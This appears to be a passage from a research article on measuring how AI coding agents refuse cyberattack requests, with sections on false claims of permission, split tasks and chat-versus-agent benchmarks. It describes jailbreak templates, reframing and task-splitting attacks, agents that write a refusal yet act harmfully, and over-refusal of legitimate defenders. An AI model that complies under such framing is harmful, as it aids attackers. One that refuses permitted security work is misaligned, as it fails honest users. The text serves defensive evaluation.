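The published average doesn't show which of these patterns occurred, and they call for different remedies. If the same seven requests fail every time, the provider can work out why the model accepts them. If the failures are scattered across the prompts, it has to make the model's refusals more consistent in general. Mythos Preview's 96.72% is ambiguous in the same way. If that version of the test also used 61 prompts, the score equals 59 out of 61. Two prompts may have failed every time, or the same number of failures may have been scattered across the whole set.

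Anthropic already reports results for planted instructions by number of attempts. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of redirecting Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, Sol's 3.1% would grow to about 38% within 15 attempts. The measured 20.0% suggests that its failures were concentrated in certain scenarios. Failures on malicious requests from users may follow a different pattern, but these results show that retrying can greatly increase the chance of failure and that assuming independence can exaggerate the risk.

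Readers could calculate a margin of error for the Claude Code test and estimate the effect of retrying if Anthropic published how many prompts failed zero times, once, twice and so on up to ten. That would take only eleven numbers per model and reveal none of the prompts.

Testers should generally add prompts before adding repetitions. With failures spread as in the middle row, running 122 prompts five times each would reduce the margin from 5.4 points to about 4, for the same 610 runs. A few repetitions are still necessary, because testers can't tell from one run per prompt whether a failure is occasional or consistent. Writing good prompts takes longer than repeating runs, which may be one reason providers use small sets.

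### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI tests its models in simulated agent environments, but its scores are harder to interpret. It gives each run a safety score from 0, for a response its policy clearly disallows, to 1, for a safe and allowed one. It averages the scores from each source of test cases and gives each source equal weight. Three of the sources are "semi-synthetic", meaning OpenAI built the environments from records of real cyber-related use. OpenAI considers these much more realistic than its two fully synthetic sources.

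GPT-6 Astra scored 0.992 out of 1 in the synthetic environments and 0.997 in the more realistic, semi-synthetic ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.998 and 0.985, so testers who used only the synthetic environments would have missed most of Sol's failures. If intermediate scores are possible, as the scale suggests, Sol's 0.985 could mean that 1.5% of runs were clearly disallowed or that 3% were partly so. OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts or runs behind these averages, or their margins of error.

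These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 89% either. The prompts differ, and a safety score isn't a refusal rate, because a model can respond safely by helping with a harmless part of a request. OpenAI also doesn't state whether the environments use the Codex harness. The simulation mentioned earlier did use Codex tasks, but OpenAI counted unwanted actions during employees' ordinary work, which measures overreach rather than refusal.

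OpenAI does report uncertainty elsewhere in the same card. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. OpenAI had made the prompts by attacking its older models, so Sol's score is weak evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users.

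The main omission is a matching over-refusal score for cyber requests. OpenAI publishes one for biology, where Astra avoided over-refusal on 97.8% of benign requests and Sol on 98.9%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. But that claim covers requests in general, and an agent can improve overall while becoming less useful for security work. OpenAI acknowledges this kind of problem with GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model whose high jailbreak scores may partly come from refusing legitimate requests.

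OpenAI's closest cyber figure is a set of completion rates for defensive tasks. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is a working demonstration that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, an access programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. The 2.4% shows how much useful security work a provider can exclude with a narrow policy, even if its model follows that policy perfectly. It isn't an over-refusal rate, since the standard policy may forbid most of that work.

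Google does not appear to have published equivalent refusal and over-refusal scores for Gemini as a coding agent. An outside tester could produce them with the method above, but the results would probably also reflect any safeguards Google applies to its public service. Only Google could easily test the model without those safeguards.

### Conditions that the Claude Code test leaves out

Anthropic's description covers tools and repetition well. It doesn't mention a hostile CLAUDE.md file, a skill containing attack instructions or a false note in saved memory. It also doesn't mention long sessions, users who argue after a refusal, or jobs split into harmless-looking pieces. Some of the 61 malicious prompts may include a false purpose, but Anthropic publishes no separate result for them. The 89% therefore can't predict what Opus 5 would have done under the conditions of the recorded attacks.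 Those conditions could plausibly lower its refusal rate, and material that exposes the user's real aims could raise it.

These conditions seem fairly easy to add in practice, because Anthropic already includes several of them in tests on other subjects. For election misuse, Anthropic ran twelve scenarios ten times each, with simulated users who gradually escalated their requests. In its influence-campaign test, the model has to run a simulated campaign lasting several weeks, deal with account bans and sometimes follow a new order from the operator halfway through. The normally trained models refused when the brief plainly stated the harmful aim, so Anthropic measured skill using versions with reduced safety training. A comparable cyber test could keep the normal model, begin with an innocent task and introduce the harmful aim once the agent has work in progress.

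## Testing whether a false purpose changes the answer

Someone who asks a coding agent to attack a website may say that the owner has agreed to a security test, and the agent usually can't check this. The GTG-1002 operators falsely made a similar claim, but honest security testers also make it in their ordinary work. Evaluators therefore need to decide how the agent should treat the claim before they can judge its response.

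*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user claimed to be a security engineer at Wikipedia and asked Claude Code to test Wikipedia's login system. Claude Code refused, partly because it couldn't verify that Wikipedia had agreed. Jones and colleagues consider the refusal appropriate if the user is malicious, but warn that security professionals would soon find an agent unusable if it refused all work on live systems.

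A claim of permission is evidence of honesty only if honest users make it more often than attackers do, and they may not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 security requests come from attackers, and that attackers claim permission in 80% of their requests and honest users in 20% of theirs. About 206 requests then contain the claim, and 8 of those come from attackers. The claim therefore raises the chance that a request comes from an attacker from 1% to about 4%. But about 96% of the requests with the claim are still honest, so an agent that refused them all would mostly hurt honest users.

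### Three ways to treat the claim

Models could give weight to what users say about their purpose, which is often the only difference between a crime and legitimate work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, point out that defenders have to discuss attacks in the same words as attackers, and argue that models should reason about intent and authorisation. But an attacker can claim a false purpose in one sentence, and if the claim gets more help, every attacker who learns this will make it.

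An admission of criminal intent is more believable than a claim of permission, because people rarely admit to a crime they aren't planning. A model can therefore refuse someone who admits to one without believing everyone who claims permission. Refusing on this basis stops only careless attackers, since others will leave the admission out.

Another option is to ignore the stated purpose and judge only the technical content of the request. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Attackers can't get a better answer by lying about their purpose, and providers can record and audit the reasons for each refusal. However, companies pay penetration testers to do what attackers do, so a content-based policy has to help both or refuse both when they send the same request.

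Providers can also verify users outside the conversation, which gives them evidence that a user can't simply type into a prompt. Linder and colleagues suggest tiers of access, from basic registration to full identity checks, with fewer restrictions for more thoroughly verified users. But a provider that confirms someone's employer doesn't know whether a server's owner has agreed to a test, and a criminal could steal a verified account. Identity checks may also exclude students and people at small firms who do legitimate work without formal credentials.

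These policies probably work better together. A provider could base its default answer on the request's content, allow more for verified users, and use the stated purpose only as a reason to allow less. Unverified professionals would still get the default answer, so the provider would have to decide how much that answer should allow.

### Rating a request by its content

The framework that Linder and colleagues published in February 2026 gives providers a way to set that default. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests, then rated them while ignoring the stated intent. When two requests had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, the experts revised the dimensions. They ended up with five:

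| Dimension | What the experts rate | Lowest and highest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied | Almost none; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The likelihood and severity of harm if the user meant to attack | Negligible; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the model's response would demonstrate | Non-expert; expert with ten or more years' experience |
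| Defensive benefit | How far the response could improve the user's defences | Negligible; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Extremely rare; extremely common |

Contribution, complexity and risk together estimate what an attacker gains. In rough terms,

value to an attacker = increase in the chance of success × harm if the attack succeeds.

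Contribution and complexity indicate the size of the increase. A model that does most of a difficult job adds more than one that does most of an easy job, which the attacker could probably have done alone. Benefit and frequency estimate the total gain to defenders across everyone who makes similar requests. Complexity also affects this gain, since an expert answer can help a defender who lacks the expertise.

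In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a review of a company's DNS configuration (the records that direct traffic for its domain name) and suggestions for safer settings. In another, a user asks the agent to turn off monitoring alerts for certain network traffic, so that data transfers outside business hours don't trigger them.

| | Safer DNS settings | Fewer monitoring alerts |
|---|---|---|
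| Offensive action contribution | Almost none | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite uncommon | Quite uncommon |
| Permissive example policy | Help | Help |
| Less permissive example policy | Help | Refuse |
| Highly restrictive example policy | Refuse | Refuse |

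The highly restrictive policy allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it blocks the DNS review even though the review is plainly useful to defenders. The permissive policy allows help with silencing the alerts, presumably because administrators sometimes have good reasons to do so, such as scheduled backups. Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three policies. The ratings make the differences between the policies easier to see, but a provider still has to choose how much risk to accept.

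Linder and colleagues also found that current models don't apply a consistent policy. Three frontier models refused a request that opened with a malicious introduction but complied when only the introduction changed. Both versions asked the model to use supplied cloud credentials to collect files that probably contained secrets, then delete the audit logs. In another comparison, three frontier models complied with the credential request but refused to help collect user posts from a website that blocks automated collection.

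Refusing the openly malicious version seems right, so the mistake was complying with the version that gave a false purpose. The experts rated the actions as contributing meaningfully to an attack, with limited defensive benefit and little legitimate use, whatever the introduction said. These examples don't show how often models make this mistake.

The ratings also have weaknesses. Experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks need, and their estimates of legitimate use depended on where they had worked. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary by Irregular, the security company where most of the research took place, reduces each dimension to low, moderate or high. That loses some detail but might make it easier for raters to agree. The framework also rates a request for advice the same as a request to carry out the work, although the difference matters a great deal for coding agents.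 Linder and colleagues suggest adding this distinction as another dimension.

In a test of false framing, experts should rate each task before anyone writes a cover story for it. Otherwise, a persuasive story could influence the experts' ratings as well as the agent.

### When a true claim leads to more refusals

The main study of defenders suggests that a claim of permission makes a model less willing to help. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B together refused 12.2% of them.

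Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of other prompts. Among prompts that contained attack vocabulary, they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate these claims with attempts to trick them, or that a justification may signal that the request is sensitive.

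The 50.0% refusal rate comes from very little data, since the published percentages fit 5 refusals out of 10 prompts with a claim and 31 out of 108 without one. The larger comparison is more reliable, but it is observational. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they knew their request sounded alarming, so the request itself could explain some of the extra refusals.

Campbell and colleagues also rephrased refused prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is closer to a controlled test, but responses vary between runs. Testers would also need to resend the refused prompts unchanged to find out how much of the drop came from removing the claim.

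The labels are also uncertain, because Campbell and colleagues identified claims by searching for keywords, including "training", which can appear in a prompt that contains no such claim. They also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. All three models date from 2024 and gave a single reply in chat, so current coding agents may behave differently. The study is still a good reason to test whether a claim increases refusals or reduces them.

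### Whether agents look at the target

An agent may be unable to verify that a user has permission, but it can often check for itself whether a target is a practice system or a real hospital's website. Jones and colleagues built a benchmark, released in June 2026, to test whether agents make this check before deciding to help.

Eight models were tested in OpenAI's Codex harness, with full autonomy inside a container. The easy version used simple mock pages with deliberate vulnerabilities. The medium version added vulnerable pages to real websites in government, healthcare, power and transport. Each model attempted 20 challenges five times, giving 800 medium runs in which the agent saw the site's real address. The table compares these with runs in which the mock pages appeared under a real website's address.

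| Model | Refused with mock pages | Refused with real websites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

Most of the models refused far more often when the target was fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in every run against the mock pages and in none against the real websites. Jones and colleagues conclude that stating a scope and rules of engagement, as professional testers do, is an extremely effective way to get models to comply. The table doesn't isolate that effect, because the pages also differed between the two versions.

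Even when agents refused, they had rarely examined the target first. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs against real websites, but it had examined the target before only 13 of those refusals. Jones and colleagues wanted agents to examine the target, recognise the danger and refuse, but this happened in only 18 of the 800 runs across all eight models.

The researchers also stopped each run after the agent's first look at the site and asked the model whether the site was a real production system. When the agent saw a real address, models recognised the site as real in 25% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. When the same kind of site appeared under a local address, recognition fell to between 0% and 15%, which suggests the models gave the address more weight than the page.

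Recognising the site didn't lead most models to refuse either. In the hard version, agents only had to study a real website and plan a security assessment, without attacking anything. Six models never refused, GPT-5.2 refused in 13% of runs and Nemotron in 4%. When asked afterwards why they had helped, models most often cited the scope and rules in the request. In 69% of the explanations they cited a defensive purpose, although the request never mentioned one. These explanations may not describe what caused the decisions, but they are consistent with the idea that professional wording made the models more likely to help.

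Jones and colleagues propose that agents always refuse offensive work on government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, always allow it on obvious practice systems, and judge everything else in context. The always-refuse rule is easy to test, but hospitals need penetration testers too, and a missed vulnerability could seriously harm them. Most security work would also have to be judged in context.

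Inspecting the target also can't establish whether its owner gave permission. A real website might belong to a company that ordered the test or to one that knows nothing about it. Because the medium version treats every acceptance as a failure, it can't show whether a model would respond correctly when permission is genuine. A test of false framing has to include cases with permission and cases without it.

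### A matched test of claimed permission

The basic design keeps the task, tools and practice system the same and changes only what the agent learns about permission. Each task needs four versions: no stated purpose, an unsupported claim, a claim with checkable evidence of scope, and a claim that the files contradict. All the claims should appear in the user's message, because storing them in an instruction file would change a second condition.

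The right answer depends on the provider's policy, so testers should write it down before running anything. For a dual-use task, such as scanning a company's network for weaknesses, the policies lead to these expectations:

| Version of the request | Stated intent counts | Only technical content counts | Outside verification counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated purpose | Default answer | Default answer | Default answer |
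| Unsupported claim | More help | Default answer | Default answer |
| Checkable evidence | More help | Default answer | More help, within the scope |
| Contradicted claim | Refuse | Default answer | Default answer at most |

Checkable evidence must come from a source the user can't edit. A letter of permission in the project folder wouldn't qualify, because an attacker could forge one. In the target-awareness benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 asked for documents after it had helped, and Jones and colleagues note that such documents would be easy to forge. A tester can instead give the agent a tool that looks up which systems the account may test. The tool's records stand in for a provider's verification system, and the agent can check the target against them.

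For the contradicted version, the tester could list different systems in those records or leave notes in the project that reveal a plan to sell stolen data. The run log should show whether the agent opened the relevant file, because failing to look is a different problem from reading the contradictory evidence and continuing anyway.

The test also needs honest work in every version, including professional assessments in which the claim is true and the policy permits the task. The invented refusal rates below are for the same dual-use tasks:

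| Agent | No purpose | Unsupported claim | Checkable evidence | Contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every claim | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Believes every claim | 70% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Checks the evidence | 70% | 65% | 10% | 95% |

A test with only false claims would make the agent that ignores every claim look excellent, even though it also refuses 70% of the users who can prove they have permission. The agent that believes every claim helps those users more often, but it helps attackers just as often. The drop in refusals from no stated purpose to an unsupported claim measures how far words alone can persuade an agent (0, 50 and 5 percentage points for the three agents). The gap in refusals between contradicted and supported claims measures whether it uses the evidence (0, 0 and 85 points).

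An agent can't do equally well for honest and dishonest users who make an unsupported claim, because both send it the same text, so the score for that claim mostly reflects which policy the agent follows. The other two claims test whether the agent can distinguish honest users from dishonest ones when it has some evidence.

Any extra sentence might change the agent's response, so some runs with no stated purpose should include a neutral sentence of similar length, such as one about a deadline. Testers should word the false purpose in several ways, in case one phrase triggers a refusal. They also need a fixed reply for agents that ask for proof, and should record these requests separately from refusals, since asking for proof achieves very little if the agent then accepts anything.

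Since each task appears in every version, testers should compare the results task by task. Suppose they run 100 tasks once with no purpose and once with an unsupported claim. The agent refuses 20 tasks only when there is no claim and 5 only when there is one. If n is the number of tasks and b and c are these two counts, then

difference = (b − c)/n = 15 percentage points

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n ≈ 9 percentage points.

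If the agent refused 70 tasks without the claim and 55 with it, comparing these totals without matching the tasks would give a margin of error of about 13 points, so the 15-point effect would only just be distinguishable from chance. The 5 tasks that the agent refused only with the claim are also worth reporting separately, because they show that the claim sometimes made the agent more cautious, as Campbell and colleagues found with chat models.

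Graders have to agree on what a refusal is, and published tests offer little help. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious coding prompts. None reported Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of agreement for its refusal labels. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

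If two graders each label 80% of runs as refusals, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only about 0.69. Young and Moody recommend using judges from several model providers, calibrating them against human labels, and publishing kappa with a confidence interval. For this test, the graders should see the agent's actions with the claimed purpose removed where possible, so that a respectable purpose doesn't make the same actions look safer.

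### Harmful work that never mentions a purpose

An attacker may not need to claim a false purpose if the agent fails to recognise the real one. Xu, Feng and colleagues at Purdue University studied this problem in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (2026). They divided cybersecurity into areas and subareas, then generated about 2,200 requests that would cause real harm if carried out but described only technical operations. Several language models checked that each request was harmful and did not state its intent.

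The researchers tested nine agents in OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents. Safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so an agent that does well on one kind of attack may do badly on another. A guardrail that checked each step detected significantly more harmful cases than refusal based on the prompt alone, though it still missed a non-trivial share. Later steps can reveal consequences that the first message left out, which may explain the improvement.

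Xu and colleagues also tried a less resource-intensive method called dry-run simulation, in which the agent's own model predicts its likely steps and their consequences before taking any action. This achieved a meaningful part of the guardrail's improvement without executing anything, which suggests that some failures happen because the model doesn't predict far enough ahead, rather than because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the harm.

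*CIBER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write and run code, similarly found that agents defended well against explicit threats but failed more often when the intent was implicit. A test that uses only openly malicious requests will therefore probably overstate how often an agent refuses in practice.

The Purdue requests match the version with no stated purpose, so they can't show the effect of a false one. The judges confirmed that the requests could cause harm, but some might still be legitimate if an authorised tester sent them. Testers who reuse the dataset should add matching permitted tasks and the other three versions. Xu lists the study as part of OpenHands Benchmarks, which should make it easier to run on newer agents.

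### Grading a split task as a whole

Splitting a task makes its purpose even harder to see. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues examined whether mid-2025 models would help low-skilled attackers who split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps. Their benchmark has eight attack tasks that a novice might realistically attempt, across five categories of attacker behaviour.

Single-prompt grading can give the worse behaviour a higher score in these cases. Suppose a job has eight pieces, each permitted by the policy on its own. An agent completes the first six, recognises that they are parts of an attack and refuses the seventh. A grader judging each request separately would record six correct answers and one over-refusal. An agent that completed all eight would receive a perfect score, despite having helped with the entire attack.

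Linder and colleagues acknowledge that under their framework, each piece can rate low on offensive action contribution even when the pieces together make up most of an attack. They recommend adding protections that account for earlier requests and combine evidence across prompts. A tester can apply the same idea by rating the combined output as if the user had asked for it in one message.

Before the run, the tester should define the harmful result, such as a marked file leaving the network, and how to detect it on the practice system. The tester then checks for that result after each piece of the task and at the end. Partial work still matters if the user could easily finish the job alone.

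The tester also needs to know when the agent could reasonably have worked out the real aim. Reviewers can read the log one piece at a time, seeing only what the agent had seen, and mark where they would stop. If most stop at piece four and the agent stops at piece seven, the agent was three pieces late. The reviewers should also judge harmless sequences, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they may spot warning signs only because they expect an attack.

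Testers should pair each harmful sequence of requests with a harmless one that uses many of the same steps for a legitimate project. An agent that refuses to continue after any three security requests would stop attacks early, but it would also abandon ordinary penetration tests halfway through. Testers can report the share of harmful sequences that reached their goal, the share of harmless ones that the agent finished, and how late it stopped.

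Sometimes the reviewers can't identify the aim even at the end. The user may have opened a new session for each piece or assigned the pieces to subagents that never saw one another's work. An agent shouldn't be blamed for missing something that nobody could have seen from its position. The attack still succeeded, so testers should count it in the overall attack success rate and check whether the provider's account monitoring detects the same sequence.

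## Comparing refusal in chat with refusal in an agent

A model that refuses to write a computer virus in chat may still write one when it has a file editor and a command line. On several benchmarks, agents refused less often than the same models did in chat. The size of the gap is uncertain, because most of these benchmarks also changed the wording of the requests, the number of attempts or the grading.

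### What to keep the same

A fair comparison uses the same model, harmful goal, framing and grader in both settings, and changes only the tools and the agent loop. For example, a tester could ask for a program that secretly records what someone types. The model can only reply with text in chat, but as an agent it can also create files and run commands on an isolated practice system. Apart from the tool descriptions, the system prompt should also be the same, because a harness usually adds a long system prompt that could change refusals by itself.

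The task must be possible in both settings. A chat model can't run a program, so if a tester asks it to carry out an attack, it may decline only because it has no tools. Asking for a program avoids this problem. The tester can save the code from the chat reply to a file and run the same checks on it as on the agent's program.

A useful third setting gives the model the tools but stops it after its first response. If the model already refuses less often there than in chat, the gap doesn't require a long run. If it refuses less often only in the full run, the later steps are probably the cause. Any automatic message that the harness sends, such as an instruction to keep going, should also go to the chat model.

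Testers should repeat the chat runs as well as the agent runs. Suppose a model refuses each request 80% of the time in both settings. If a tester tries each request once in chat and gives only the refused ones to the agent, the agent will accept 20% of them. The model would also accept 20% of them in a second chat run, so the tester would be wrong to blame the tools. The tester should also count the requests that the model accepted in chat and refused as an agent.

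### AgentHarm

In *AgentHarm*, an early comparison, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 openly malicious agent tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. The agents used simulated tools, such as a fake search engine and a fake email account. For comparison, the researchers wrote similar requests that a model could answer in one chat reply. They ran both sets with and without a jailbreak template, a fixed block of text placed around each request to make the model comply.

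| Model | Refused as agent | Refused in chat | Refused as agent, with template | Refused in chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

The models refused more in chat in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku with the template, which refused more as an agent.

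Andriushchenko and colleagues report using 76 tasks, but all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 44, and most don't for 76. With 44 tasks, the 43-point difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the template has a 95% margin of about 19 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the template, the same model's difference is three tasks.

The chat requests were also similar, but not identical, to the agent requests, and some may have been easier to recognise as harmful. The researchers had adapted the chat template for agents by mentioning tool calls, which may have made it work better on agents. These models are now old, so AgentHarm is useful mainly as evidence that a gap existed in 2024.

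### JAWS-Bench

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, came closer to a controlled test with a benchmark called JAWS-Bench. They gave seven models explicit requests for malicious programs, first directly and then through the OpenHands agent. Judging from the agent percentages, there were 80 requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each model had refused and whether its output was harmful. The researchers checked 100 of the benchmark's agent results by hand and disagreed with its judgments on three.

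| Model | Attack success in chat | Attack success as agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.14% | 15.00% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.75% | 60.00% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.42% | 63.75% | 1.47 |
| Mistral Large | 32.35% | 57.50% | 1.78 |
| o1 | 10.00% | 18.75% | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.00% | 72.50% | 2.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.25% | 26.25% | 2.33 |

Saha and colleagues report that attack success was on average 1.6 times as high with the agent. This figure is the mean of seven ratios, so it gives a lot of weight to models that started low. Qwen3-235B has the highest ratio, but DeepSeek-R1's attack success rose by more percentage points. The mean rate across the models rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, a ratio of about 1.4.

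By contrast, GPT-4.1 had a higher recorded refusal rate in the agent than in chat, but probably not because it became more cautious. Saha and colleagues estimate from its logs that it agreed to help in about 35% of the agent runs, close to its chat result. It often asked for clarification when nobody was there to answer, and didn't create the files. The judge's rules count an empty folder as a refusal.

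The tools alone may not explain the increase for the other models. When a model refused, OpenHands automatically told it to continue and not to ask a human for help. In Saha and colleagues' example, the model then reinterpreted the request as an educational exercise and wrote the program. The chat runs apparently had no such follow-up, so the agent result combines the effect of tools with the effect of asking again. Three of the chat percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 80, so some chat runs may be missing.

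The choice of harness also affects the results. On the same explicit requests, GPT-4.1 had an attack success rate of 28.75% in another open-source harness, SWE-agent, compared with 15.00% in OpenHands. A gap between chat and agent measured in one harness may therefore differ in size in another.

### Harmful requests as code or prose

Agents often receive code where a chat model would receive ordinary language, and this can also affect whether they refuse. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by presenting the same risky operations as Python or Bash code and as descriptions in ordinary language. The operations ranged from deleting system files to running code with security bugs. A GPT-4 agent refused the descriptions less often than the code, and was more likely to complete the operations when they were described. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agent did not recognise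 the risk until it had turned the description into code.

Their test of malware writing suggests the opposite. They gave models a function's name and a detailed description of what it should do, laid out as a programming exercise, and most of the models rarely refused. The same models had rejected plain-language requests for malware on earlier benchmarks, but those benchmarks used different prompts, so this is weaker evidence than the first comparison. Still, a tester who sends prose to the chat model and code to the agent can't tell whether the tools or the format changed the result.

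Guo and colleagues also ran nine models on the malware prompts with and without an agent loop. All nine refused less often as agents. The median drop was about 5 percentage points, but GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 87.5% to 30.6%. Using the same prompts in both settings makes this a better comparison than most, but the agents also saw a judge's score for their previous attempt and could try again. The judge gave refusals the lowest score, so some models may have stopped refusing in response to the low scores.

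### A refusal rate compared with a success rate

A published gap can also be the difference between two numbers that measure different things. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out risky operations from RedCode when the request looked like ordinary testing or debugging. A program checked the practice system for the harmful effect, so an agent couldn't pass or fail on its words alone.

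Ge and colleagues report that agents refused 44.36% of direct requests for operations written as code, and that attacks succeeded on 73.61% after reframing. They call the 29.25-point difference a security gap, but it doesn't show how much reframing changed, because many of the 55.64% of direct requests that agents didn't refuse could already have led to successful attacks. The comparison for operations described in text has the same problem. Agents refused 28.02% of those direct requests, which would leave 71.98% not refused, more than the 53.93% success rate reported after reframing.

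The proper baseline is the success rate on direct requests, and the paper's detailed results contain it. Averaging the 12 open-source combinations of agent and model gives direct success rates of exactly 44.36% and 28.02%. The paper appears to have labelled these success rates as refusal rates. The averages from the detailed results are:

| Form of the operation | Refused when direct | Succeeded when direct | Refused after reframing | Succeeded after reframing |
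|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 33.77% | 44.36% | 3.83% | 73.61% |
| Text | 52.30% | 28.02% | 9.58% | 52.93% |

The final figure is one point below the 53.93% in the paper's summary. With the labels corrected, success rose by about 29 points on code and 25 on text. Reframing and retrying therefore had a substantial effect, but both columns show results for agents, so the increase can't be a difference between chat and agents.

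Retries explain much of the increase, at least for one agent. Each direct request had one attempt, while a reframed request could go through two rounds of revision with up to four variants each. For a GPT-4o agent, reframing without feedback or revision cut refusals from 38.27% to 7.60% but raised success only from 60.40% to 61.07%, because most of the requests it stopped refusing failed instead. Measuring refusals alone would therefore have overstated the effect on successful attacks. With feedback and revision, success reached 93.70%.

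Ge and colleagues found a change in the same direction in commercial products. On operations written as code, the success rate rose from 79.65% to 96.67% in Codex with GPT-5.1, and from 69.81% to 92.45% in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. RedCode includes operations that an agent may have good reason to perform, such as running poorly written programs, so the high starting rates don't mean that the products accept most cyberattacks.

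RedCode's finding that GPT-4 was more cautious about code than prose also doesn't seem to apply to agents in general. When given direct requests, the agents refused text requests more often than code requests on average. The gap was extreme for GPT-5.1 in one simple harness, where it refused 85.90% of text requests and 12.00% of code requests.

### Matched tests from 2026

The most closely matched recent test is *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026). It uses 384 sets of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set has a chat version, a version for a model with tools, and a second tool version with jailbreak-style pressure. The test applies 20 fixed rules to tool calls instead of relying on a judge to decide whether they are harmful. The rules check, for example, whether a call requested protected data or skipped a required approval.

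Among the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when the same model had tools and no added pressure. Gupta and colleagues use this share as their main measure so that models with low refusal rates can't distort it. The measure leaves out harmful requests that a model didn't refuse in chat, so the table also gives these as a share of all harmful requests for each model.

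| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call on requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Only Qwen and Llama made unsafe calls on a larger share of requests than they had accepted in chat, and the difference for Qwen is too large to dismiss. The other three models had lower rates with tools, though each made unsafe calls on some requests it had refused in chat. The lower rates don't show that tools made these models safer, because the rules wouldn't detect a harmful text answer given without a call.

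The wording also differed, since the tool versions named the tools to use. Another October 2026 paper, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), suggests that such changes could matter. The researchers gave models a tool for reading web pages and varied parts of harmful requests. Replacing the requested action with a neutral one changed the rate of tool use by 19 percentage points, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8 points.

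Nawal and colleagues also found that models wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the cases where they used the tool for a harmful request. The benchmark *Mind the GAP* (2026) measures this combination of a written refusal and a forbidden tool call. In Nawal's test, the tool could only read a page, so the call did little harm by itself, but a coding agent's commands can do real damage.

Testers should therefore record the text and the action separately:

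| What the agent writes | Harmful action occurs | No harmful action occurs |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | Successful attack, despite the refusal | Refusal |
| It agrees to help | Successful attack | Failed or unfinished attempt |

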